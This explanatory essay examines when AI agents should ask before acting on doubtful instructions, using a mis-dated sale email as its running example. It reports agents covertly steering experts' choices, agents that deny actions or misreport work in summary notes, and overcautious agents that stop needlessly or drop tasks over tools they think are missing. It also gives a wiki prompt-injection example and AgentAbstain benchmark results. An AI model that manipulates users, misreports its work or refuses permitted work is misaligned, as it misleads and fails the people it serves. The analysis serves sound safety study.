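Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that when experts hand work to an agent, people usually assume the experts still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited specialists in causal inference, which uses data to work out whether one thing causes another. Each specialist spent about an hour using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the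 program.

The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

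They chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, against an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rates for the separate decisions:

| Decision | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | 82% |
| Which farms to include | 81% |

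Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, they changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

Few people seemed aware of the agent's influence, or at least few reported it. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

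#### How far this applies to the sale email

The study doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible and it was reasonable to accept a good argument for either. Herdağdelen and colleagues had also strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable, and they tested only one task with one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

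The agent's influence was weaker where the analysts had something firm to compare its advice with. For the final recommendation, they had their own estimate and a threshold from the cooperative's board. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. In the main analysis, the chance of an effect at least this large, if the agent had no influence, was about 7%. But the analysts' earlier choices had shaped their estimate, so the agent may have affected the recommendation indirectly.

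An owner who knows when the sale starts is better placed than the analysts, because there is a right answer that the owner can look up. The risk is greater for an owner who is unsure. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. People who saw the AI's deliberately wrong suggestions said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

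The shop's version of saying "I don't know" is saying "let me check with the supplier." A confident suggestion could lead the shop to skip that check, which would have revealed the error. Experience may offer little protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which property agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but most of the agents denied being influenced.

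#### What a "yes" tells the agent

A suggested answer also makes the reply less informative. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the owner means Monday 15 June, and owners who do mean that date always say yes. The agent then learns less from a "yes" the more often owners agree to a wrong date.

| Owners who say yes to a wrong suggestion | Chance that the date is right after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
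| 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% |

The 60% figure is borrowed from the analysts who gave up a stated preference, and an owner who remembers the date would probably agree to a wrong one much less often. But if owners did agree 60% of the time, the agent would still have a one-in-five chance of sending the wrong date, and the owner's approval would make that date look confirmed.

Mediafax reports two of the remedies the researchers proposed. The agent can present the arguments for both options, or it can ask for the person's view before giving its own. The second works only if the agent doesn't then argue, since many analysts who had stated a preference dropped it once the agent disagreed. An open question such as "When does the sale start?" can also fail, because an owner with the wrong date in mind can repeat it. The agent has to mention that 14 June is a Sunday, which the owner can check, and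 can give its own guess afterwards.

Removing all suggestions would go too far, because they save time and are often right. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. The second group had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference, but there is no sign that it made the work worse overall.

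### Whether people read notes

A note is easier to miss than a question. The user has to respond to a permission prompt, even if only to dismiss it, but can move on to the next task without reading a note. Staff who would need half the working week to read their agents' output won't read every note at the end of it.

Whether someone reads a note probably depends on what they do with the work next. The owner has to open a draft email before sending it, so they are likely to see a note at the top. If the agent has already sent the email, the note matters more, but the owner may see "done" in a notification and never open the full report.

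Neither the permission experiment nor the analyst study measured how often people read an agent's closing notes. Testers who approve a dangerous command even when it fills the prompt are unlikely to read the last paragraph of a long summary closely, but users who reject 39% of plans evidently read some of what agents write. The 95% used earlier for an attentive owner is therefore best treated as an assumption about one careful person reading one short note, and a developer shouldn't apply it to a user who receives 20 reports a day.

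### Whether notes are accurate

Even a careful reader can't correct an assumption that the note leaves out. Research on data analysis agents gives indirect evidence of how this can happen, because these agents make many choices that users see only in a summary.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing prior beliefs but the same data and question, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents reported different and often opposing conclusions, and the researchers could trace how this happened because they had logged the whole analysis. They warn that agents make selective data analysis much easier to do and much harder for others to detect. Someone who saw only one agent's conclusion could not tell that other reasonable choices had led to a different one.

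A summary can also fail to match the work it summarizes. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested a prompt that encouraged agents to confirm a hypothesis. The agents' numerical estimates hardly changed, but one agent's final verdict flipped. A user who read only the verdict would have come to a different conclusion, even though the numbers were nearly the same.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents rarely record the beliefs behind their decisions. In tasks on medicine, elections and geopolitical forecasting, its experiments gave agents the same numbers but changed what the numbers were said to represent. In some settings, this changed both how the agents worked and what they concluded. If an agent doesn't record such an influence, its note is unlikely to warn the user about it.

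A changed date is much simpler to report than a statistical method, so these results may overstate the problem for the sale email. But agents can misreport simple facts too, like the ones that took an action they should have withheld and then denied it. The software around the model can reduce the risk by building the factual part of the note from its own log, using the words in the instruction, the words in the email, and the time it was sent. This would show the owner that "14" had become "15" even if the agent didn't mention it. The agent would still have to explain why it made the change, and the log can't list an assumption that isn't visible in the text.

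### What to put in a question or a note

A useful question gives the facts that conflict, the likely reading, the consequence of a mistake, and a choice the user can't make without thinking. A note needs the same facts, but because the agent has already acted, the note offers a way to correct the result. The table shows a bad and a good version of each for the sale email, assuming the website lists the shop as closed on Sundays.

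| | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Your campaign is ready! I noticed a small date inconsistency, so I'll go with Monday 15 June. OK to send?" | "I haven't sent the sale email. You wrote 'Monday 14 June', but 14 June is a Sunday. Which date should your 4,000 customers see: Sunday 14 June, Monday 15 June or another date? Your website says you close on Sundays, so the 15th seems likelier. I can't recall the email once it's sent." |
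| Note | "Your campaign went out successfully. I checked all links, removed duplicate addresses and made minor formatting and date adjustments." | "The sale email went out at 10:02 with 'Monday 15 June'. You wrote 'Monday 14 June', but 14 June is a Sunday. If the sale starts on Sunday, reply 'Sunday' and I'll send all 4,000 customers a correction. Please check the date on your posters too." |

The bad question combines two decisions, so an owner who answers "OK" to approve the sending also accepts the date, perhaps without thinking about it. "Small date inconsistency" doesn't say what the conflict is and makes it sound unimportant. The good question quotes the owner's words, which makes the slip visible and prevents the reply "as I said". It takes about 15 seconds to read.

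The agent puts its guess after the options and gives the fact behind it. This won't remove the guess's influence, since the analysts were influenced even though their agents gave reasons too. But the owner can easily judge this reason, and may know that the shop is opening specially that Sunday. If the owner is certain to know the answer, the agent can leave the guess out.

The list should include "Another date" because both of the other dates could be wrong if the owner copied the line from the 2021 announcement. With only two buttons, an owner in a hurry might pick the nearer one. The options should also appear in calendar order, because if the agent always put its preferred date first, the owner would soon learn to press the first button.

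Making the owner type "CONFIRM" would be a poor substitute for having them pick a date, which is the decision itself. As Aza Raskin argued about warnings, people attend to the typing instead of the decision. If the software must preselect an option, it should preselect "don't send yet", like the menu in the backup trial, so that a careless keystroke delays the mailing instead of sending a wrong one.

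The good note starts with what happened and fits in a notification, but it would be useless at the bottom of a page about links and duplicate addresses.

Developers can check whether such questions work by comparing how often users accept a suggestion with how often it turns out to be right. Suppose an agent's suggested dates are right 70% of the time, judging by later corrections, and owners accept 97% of all the dates it suggests. Even if they accept every right date, they also accept 27 of every 30 wrong ones. The developer should then reword the question or have the agent look elsewhere for the date.

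## The rules developers set for chat and for agents

Few users tell a model when to ask and when to go ahead, so the companies that build models write general rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies also advise developers on writing prompts, and some of that advice is to instruct agents never to stop for questions.

### How OpenAI's 2025 rules treat a suspected mistake

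The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines have the least authority, and a model can set them aside based on context alone. For example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies if a user asks for a realistic pirate voice.

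Under OpenAI's rules, the model collects every instruction that might apply before it responds. It should typically ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that is "suspected to be mistaken".

Taken alone, this would let an agent correct "Monday 14 June" in the sale email without mentioning it. But another root rule covers how to read instructions. When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to offer a "robust answer" or a "safe guess" where possible, state its assumptions, and ask questions if needed. A robust answer works under more than one reading, such as a draft with two versions of the date line. To make a safe guess, the model would flag the problem and proceed, for example by writing "Monday 15 June" and noting the change.

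OpenAI is more cautious about agents. It says that if the user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. In the decision rule, that is pLu, the expected loss that a repair can't recover, which is $360 for the sent email and nothing for the draft. OpenAI doesn't give a figure above which the agent should ask, so the model has to judge when to ask.

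The model should take special care in three situations:

- The instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory details.
- The instruction may have come from someone else, for example in text that the user pasted without reading.

In all three, the model should lean towards asking before any potentially costly action. The sale email is a clear case of contradictory details.

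In one of OpenAI's examples, a user makes a sound request to apply the new security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page. Among ordinary policy updates, it now contains directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. The assistant should read the page, explain what looks wrong and ask for confirmation before changing anything. Reading the page has no side effects, so the assistant can look for problems before it needs to ask.

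OpenAI also limits how suspicious the model should be. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and it should avoid asking trivial questions. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely object but respects the final decision. If the owner confirms that the email should go out with "Monday 14 June", the agent should send it that way.

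### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

An agent that books a trip or rolls out new software can't ask about every step, so OpenAI requires a scope of autonomy, meaning agreed limits within which the agent may act without asking again. The scope sets out which parts of the task the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent), and when it must stop for approval.

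A product's design can set the scope. If a programmer has turned on "auto-apply code" and asks for a fix to a memory leak, the assistant can edit the file directly. For other tasks, the agent proposes a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip from San Francisco to London on 15–18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists the flights, three hotel nights and transfers, states that it will assume non-stop flights, and proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit.

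Such a summary can reveal a mistaken instruction before the agent spends any money. A traveller who meant April may notice the error when they see "return 18 March" in a short list. The budget also limits what the agent can spend if the traveller doesn't notice, although a missed meeting could cost more than the trip.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must stay within it, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If the agent can't finish the task within that scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it must ask the user to widen it. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The same limits apply to any other agents it gives work to.

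OpenAI recommends storing the scope as a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so the surrounding software can enforce it. Such a record would survive the kind of compaction that erased Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

A scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that if users must repeatedly confirm trivial actions, they may get used to confirming everything, as the testers who approved dangerous commands apparently did. A good scope should settle the most important uncertainties and avoid unnecessary interruptions, both when the user agrees to it and later.

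For work within scope, OpenAI asks agents to choose the least disruptive method. It prefers actions the agent can reverse to ones the user would have to reverse. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional email from the last six months. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The instruction is clear and may be exactly what the user wants, so the risk is that the agent will pick the wrong messages.

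### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation, and that being faithful to intent means more than following instructions literally. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

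The revision warns that a model can fail by following only the words of an instruction, which goes wrong in cases the user didn't foresee, or by privately deciding what the user "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them. This matches the earlier objections to silent compliance and silent correction.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions on his blog, thezvi, OpenAI now expects the model to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where it can. The model should check with the user if they might not endorse their own request after thinking about it, or if they may have missed an opportunity. It can also offer a safer alternative.

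OpenAI gives an angry email as an example of a request someone might regret. The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reconsider. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made."

Someone who asks an agent to send an angry email wants that message to go to that person, so the agent would be carrying out the request correctly and the instruction isn't mistaken in the sense used here. The owner who writes "Monday 14 June" would want to know about the error at any time, but the sender of an angry email may be aware of the likely consequences and resent the question. The model also has less evidence, because it can check a date against a calendar but can only guess whether someone will feel differently tomorrow. The case for asking is therefore strongest when the message is likely to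 do lasting damage. Once the user has confirmed it, asking again would be paternalistic.

Another new passage in OpenAI's Model Spec covers information from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model relying on such information should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, instead of silently deciding. It must also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

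This rule matters for mistaken instructions because the sign of an error is often a conflict between the request and the model's memory. If the owner has opened every previous sale on a Monday and now asks for an email announcing a Wednesday sale, that is a reason to question the date, but not to change it to Monday. The owner said Wednesday, and the model only inferred the preference for Mondays.

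When the stakes are lower, stating the assumption may be enough. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned preferring predictable hours. The model can use that preference in the comparison, provided the user can see and correct it.

An instruction can also be worded more broadly than the user means. In an example reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. The model may not invent a death in the family, and it doesn't need to ask whether "by any means" allows that lie. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

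### The invoice with new bank details

The revision's clearest example of an agent that should pause involves a user who has authorized the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking. One month, the invoice lists different bank details. The model should stop and ask before it pays. Clubic points out that a request to change bank details is often the first sign of a fraudster posing as a supplier.

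The payment is within the user's stated limits because the supplier's name and the amount both qualify, so a program that checked only those two conditions would pay it. OpenAI expects the model to consider why the user gave permission. Presumably the user expected these payments to be routine, and a changed account number means this one may not be.

One detail can change whether an agent should pause to ask, as an example with made-up figures shows. An agent is about to pay a $4,000 invoice. The user would catch 95% of bad payments if asked, and the bank can recover only 10% of a payment to a fraudster. If one routine invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, asking about each is worth about $3.40, which may be less than the user's time is worth. If the invoice lists new bank details and this raises the chance of fraud to 5%, asking is worth about $171.

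The question also has to lead to a useful check. If the agent only asks, "The bank details have changed. Should I pay?", a user who assumes the supplier has switched banks may quickly say yes. The agent should tell the user to call the supplier on a number from an earlier invoice, because a fraudster could have put a false phone number on the new one.

### The dessert order

In another example, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. Later, the user asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask once whether the user wants to make an exception, and place the order if they say yes. If the user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking.

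The reason for the earlier instruction applies to only one of the two orders. The user wanted protection from their own impulses, and an order for a class party isn't one. A filter that blocked the word "cake" or every order from a bakery would stop both.

Mowshowitz explains that the example follows from OpenAI's general rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. If the user says "order me a lava cake even though I told you not to," the model should order it. If the user just asks for the cake, they may have forgotten the earlier instruction, so the model checks.

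Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. He would let them set a rule that takes considerable effort to cancel later. The original request was meant to restrain the user at the moment of temptation, but the user is also the one answering the agent's question at that moment. Having to say "yes" once does little to restrain them, especially if they are used to approving an agent's requests.

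But a firm lock can trap a user whose circumstances have changed. Someone who needs sugar quickly for a medical reason shouldn't have to argue with a shopping agent. A delay might address both concerns. The user could ask in advance for a 20-minute wait before any dessert order, with an exception for emergencies. A shop owner could require an overnight delay before any mailing to the whole customer list, to leave time to notice a wrong date.

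### Whether the examples are too easy

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have several good reasons for the same answer. Neither a model nor a reader can learn from these examples how to decide a difficult case.

The invoice is an easy case. The amount may be thousands of dollars, the payment is hard to recover and the warning sign is well known, so almost any sensible rule would require the agent to stop. A $90 invoice from a supplier who announced a change of bank in a letter the week before would be harder. The sale email is also harder, since a wrong weekday might cost the shop a lot of money or none.

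He also objects to an example in which a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. An old order confirmation from another restaurant mentions that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The model shouldn't order without mentioning the allergy to the user, or share that private information with the restaurant without permission.

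Mowshowitz finds this odd because pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, and someone with a severe allergy is unlikely to request it. The order is therefore a better example of a possibly mistaken instruction than of a missing note. The user may have forgotten what is in the dish, or may be ordering for somebody else. Offering to add a note assumes that the user should have the dish at all. Asking "Pad thai usually contains peanuts, and an earlier order mentions your severe allergy. Is this for you?" would address the danger directly.

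### Side-effect control moves from root to user level

In the 2025 version, the duty to control and communicate side effects was a root rule. The 2026 revision makes it a user-level principle and, according to Infobae, gives clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. A user-level principle applies by default, but users can explicitly override it, and under the 2025 definition, so can developers.

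The practical effect may be small, since users could already authorize side effects by agreeing to a wide scope. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it changes nothing functionally.

The change makes sense because a root rule that nobody can waive is a poor fit for some work. For example, the owner of a test server may want an agent to delete and rebuild files all day without looking for the gentlest method. The override must also be explicit, so a model shouldn't treat a user's impatient tone as permission to stop taking care.

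The risk is greater when a developer is the one who waives confirmation. If an app's developer writes "never confirm before sending", a shop owner using the app may not know about that line but would bear the loss from a wrong mailing. A developer's instructions also outrank the user's, so the owner may not be able to turn confirmation back on. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting developers waive confirmation only for effects that fall on themselves, or by requiring them to tell users.

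One part of the old rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this requirement, an agent that suspected a test might send an email it had doubts about, assuming no customers would receive it. Mowshowitz argues that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. But OpenAI's list of side effects includes ticket purchases and sent emails, which are often what the user requested, so the wording may matter less than he fears.

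### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Like an exemplary professional, Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken but respect the decision of the person in charge. For instance, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them, since the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them.

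Anthropic also says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before it starts a task, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. The company compares this to a surgeon with concerns about an operation, who should decline it beforehand rather than stop in the middle.

When doubts arise later, during a long task, waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid that delay. Claude can send a question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible. But it should take special care with potentially destructive actions, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

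| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How to read an instruction | By its wording, purpose and context | Neither too literally nor too liberally |
| A suspected mistake | State the assumption, or ask before a potentially costly action | Point it out and respect the person's decision |
| Doubts before the work starts | Settle the most important ones when agreeing on the scope | Raise them then if possible, to avoid stopping halfway |
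| Doubts during a long task | Continue within the scope and ask before going beyond it | Ask while continuing, or make choices visible and reversible |
| A destructive action | Choose a reversible method and take precautions such as a backup | Pause immediately beforehand, when confirmation is most valuable |
| Signs that the task is only a test | Treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise | Be slow to conclude that the situation is unreal |

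Under both sets of rules, the agent writes the sale email, loads the addresses and asks about the date before sending. The rules differ more in how they limit the agent. OpenAI's scope has a budget, a time limit and a list of tools, all of which software can check without relying on the model. Anthropic's text relies more on Claude to recognize destructive steps, which helps with steps nobody thought to list but fails if Claude misjudges one.

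The two approaches work well together. A spending limit would stop an agent from paying a $20,000 invoice by mistake, but the agent would need judgment to question a $4,000 invoice with a strange account number.

### Prompting guides that tell agents to keep going

Developers who build agents often have the opposite complaint, that the agent stops too soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, includes sample text they can copy into their prompts. The text tells the agent to continue until it has solved the whole problem and never to hand the work back because it is uncertain. The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it after finishing, rather than ask the user to confirm it.

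OpenAI kept this emphasis in its guide for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Its sample prompt for coding tells the agent to have a strong bias towards action, and to make a change even if the instruction is somewhat ambiguous.

Anthropic's prompting advice for its Claude 4 models lets developers choose how readily Claude acts. One sample prompt tells Claude to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear and to look up missing details with its tools. Another tells it to make no changes until the user clearly asks for them. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added a sample prompt that encourages Claude to take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests, but tells it to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people.

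The sample prompt that OpenAI gives developers for GPT-5 forbids the agent from asking questions, which seems to conflict with the Model Spec's guidance that agents should lean towards asking before actions with serious consequences. The reason given in the prompt is that the agent can always adjust its work later. That is usually true of code under version control, so there it is better for the agent to proceed and document its assumption.

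In the same guide, OpenAI also advises developers to treat actions differently according to their risk, and to define which actions are safe and when the agent may return to the user. A shopping agent should ask about a payment if it has even slight doubt, but about a search only if it is very unsure. A coding agent should be quicker to ask about deleting a file than about searching for text. With these thresholds, the guide applies the Model Spec's principles to low-stakes work.

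The conflict arises when a developer copies the sample without the thresholds. An agent that has emailed the wrong date to 4,000 customers can't "adjust later" once they have read it. In such cases, a model should consider the developer's goal. An instruction not to ask about assumptions was probably meant to prevent needless interruptions, and it doesn't clearly authorize an irreversible mailing with a contradictory date. But the word "never" leaves the model to guess whether the instruction covers this case, and since October 2026 the rule on side effects no longer has root authority over the developer's prompt.

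Developers can avoid the conflict by naming the exceptions in the same prompt: "Make reasonable assumptions and list them at the end. Ask before you send, pay, publish or permanently delete anything that looks doubtful." They should also block those actions in the software if a mistake would be serious, because a model may not follow the prompt.

### Default responses in four settings

The right default depends largely on whether someone is available to answer a question and whether the model can take actions. In a live chat, the user can correct a draft immediately. A supervised agent can get an answer almost as quickly, but its mistake may already have had effects outside the conversation.

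In an automated call, a program sends the model a request and uses the reply without showing it to anyone first. OpenAI notes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its rules on underspecified instructions matter especially for agents, which must fill in details themselves while controlling side effects. Automated calls raise a further problem, because the model may be unable to detect that no person is present. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 rules that a model can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what happens to its output.

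The shop's website software might request a banner from a model each night and publish the reply. If the instruction contains "Monday 14 June" and the model replies "Does the sale start on Sunday or Monday?", that question will appear on the home page. So would a note above the banner text. The developer should therefore give the model a separate field for warnings and a way to return no result. If the model uses either, the software can keep the old banner and alert the owner.

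An unattended agent has more options because it can usually leave a message and continue with other work, but it shouldn't treat the user's absence as wider permission. If the user approved a mailing before leaving but didn't know about the date conflict, that approval doesn't settle which date to use.

The defaults below follow from the companies' rules and the comparison of expected losses. They assume the model has a real doubt about the instruction.

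| Setting | Default response | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat | Flag and proceed: write the draft and state the assumption at the top | Ask first if a wrong guess would waste a lot of work or the user may act on the answer without checking it |
| Automated call with nobody to answer | Use the safest reading and put the doubt in a warning field | Return no result if no reading is safe or the format has no room for a warning and an error would be costly |
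| Supervised agent | Do the reversible work, then pause for confirmation before the doubtful, costly step | Flag and proceed if the step is cheap or fully reversible, or if the user has already considered this doubt and approved the step |
| Unattended agent | Continue with unaffected, reversible work, record assumptions, and hold the doubtful, costly step while a message waits for the user | Act within the agreed scope if waiting would clearly do more harm; stop when the scope's time limit expires |

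## What models do in tests

The companies have rules for how a model should handle a doubtful instruction. Researchers test what models actually do by giving them flawed instructions in simulated workplaces and recording whether they ask, refuse or go ahead.

### How an ask-or-act test works

A test based on the sale email could run like this:

1. The researcher writes a sound instruction, "Email our 4,000 customers that the sale starts on Monday 15 June", and changes one detail, so that the 15th becomes the 14th.
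2. A second model plays the shop owner. It has the true date but gives it only if the agent asks.
3. The agent works with an imitation of the mailing service, which records every email without delivering it.
4. A program searches the record for a sent email, and a third model reads the agent's reply and decides whether the agent asked, refused or carried on.

The test needs both checks in the last step. An agent that sends the email and then writes "I'd like to confirm the date first" could fool a judge who reads only the reply. An agent that stops without explaining why would pass if a program checked only whether the email was sent.

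If a test contained only flawed instructions, an agent could get a perfect score by questioning everything. A fair test therefore pairs each flawed instruction with a sound one and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability a gets a pair right with probability a(1 − a), because it has to act on the sound instruction and hold back on the flawed one. This probability is zero if the agent always acts or always asks, and it is at most 25%.

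### Sound and flawed versions of the same task

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, AgentAbstain, on this principle. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, and the two versions of a task differ in a single detail of the instruction, the data or the tools. Each of the 17 models attempted every task once. To pass a flawed version, an agent had to ask or refuse, and if the task involved changing something, it also had to avoid making that change. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed.

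No model got as many as 60% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly went ahead on 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is an approximate calculation from the paper's other measures.

| Model | Went ahead on sound tasks | Held back on flawed tasks | Both versions right | Questioned or refused sound tasks |
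|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 70% | 50% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place with very different habits. To separate a model's judgment from its readiness to act, Liu and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of flawed tasks on which a model asks or refuses, F the share of sound tasks on which it does the same, and z the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

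d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A model with a higher d′ is better at telling flawed tasks from sound ones, and a model with a higher c needs more evidence before it stops. Solving the two equations for F gives the last column of the table.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same d′, 1.73 and 1.78, so they are about equally good at spotting a flaw. Their values of c are 0.01 and 0.47, which means Opus stops more readily. Neither habit suits every job, so a shop owner might prefer Opus's caution for a mailing to 4,000 customers and GPT-5.5's readiness to proceed for a draft, where a note can replace a question.

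Results for a single task are less stable than these averages. When each model attempted every flawed task three times, GPT-5.5's result varied on 16.2% of tasks and that of Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, varied on 37.3%. If an owner sent the same mistaken instruction twice, the model might ask about it the first time but send the mailing the second time.

### How many questions would be needless

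Half the tasks in AgentAbstain are flawed. The share in ordinary work is probably much smaller, so at the same rates, more of a model's stops would be unnecessary. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 instructions in a shop are flawed. At its test rates, Opus 4.7 would stop for about 16 of the 20 flawed instructions and about 187 of the 980 sound ones, so only one stop in 13 would have a good reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro would stop for about 14 flawed instructions and 55 sound ones, so one stop in five would have a good reason.

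The rate of needless stops may be lower in practice, because the correct tasks in the test closely resemble flawed ones, whereas many of a shop's requests are simple and familiar. Still, if mistakes are rare, even an agent that rarely raises false alarms can ask more needless questions than useful ones.

Agents sometimes ask needless questions for reasons unrelated to the instruction. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that wrongly conclude they lack a tool and then drop part of the task or ask the user about it. Agents also abandon conditional requests even though they could check the condition themselves. If an owner writes "cancel the order if there is no fee", the agent should check for a fee before asking anything.

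### Instructions that contain an error

AgentAbstain covers eight kinds of flaw. The table shows the five on which the models did worst, with averages over all 17 models.

| Flaw | Example | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | Send "the patient's record" without naming the patient | 51% |
| The action has several meanings | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| The stakes are high and the user may not have considered them | Post the user's salary details in a company chat channel | 36% |
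| The requirements contradict each other | Book a flight from Paris for the day the user goes to Paris | 33% |
| Sources disagree | A file is labelled 2024, but the registry says 2025 | 28% |

For the other three kinds, in which the agent lacks a tool, a tool breaks or a risk emerges during the work, the averages were between 55% and 67%.

The sale email is an example of contradictory requirements. On those tasks, the models went ahead on 90% of the sound versions but held back on only 41% of the flawed ones. They could do the work but lost points by carrying on despite the contradiction. Opus 4.7 got 68.6% of these pairs right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 63.5%. No other model reached 44%, and GPT-5.4 got 18.8%. Each kind of flaw has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a model's score by about three percentage points.

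Tasks like the Paris example are hard to score. The user may have written "from" but meant "to", and then the best reply would point out the slip and show flights in the other direction. Someone could also land in Paris in the morning and leave that night, which would make the instruction unusual but possible. Liu and colleagues expect the agent to refuse and explain the contradiction.

The researchers excluded instructions in which the user overrides a normal policy, so that agents wouldn't earn points for objecting to unusual wishes. The scores therefore don't show whether a model can tell a mistake from an unusual request that the user means, such as the shop's 90% discount.

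#### Errors that appear only during the work

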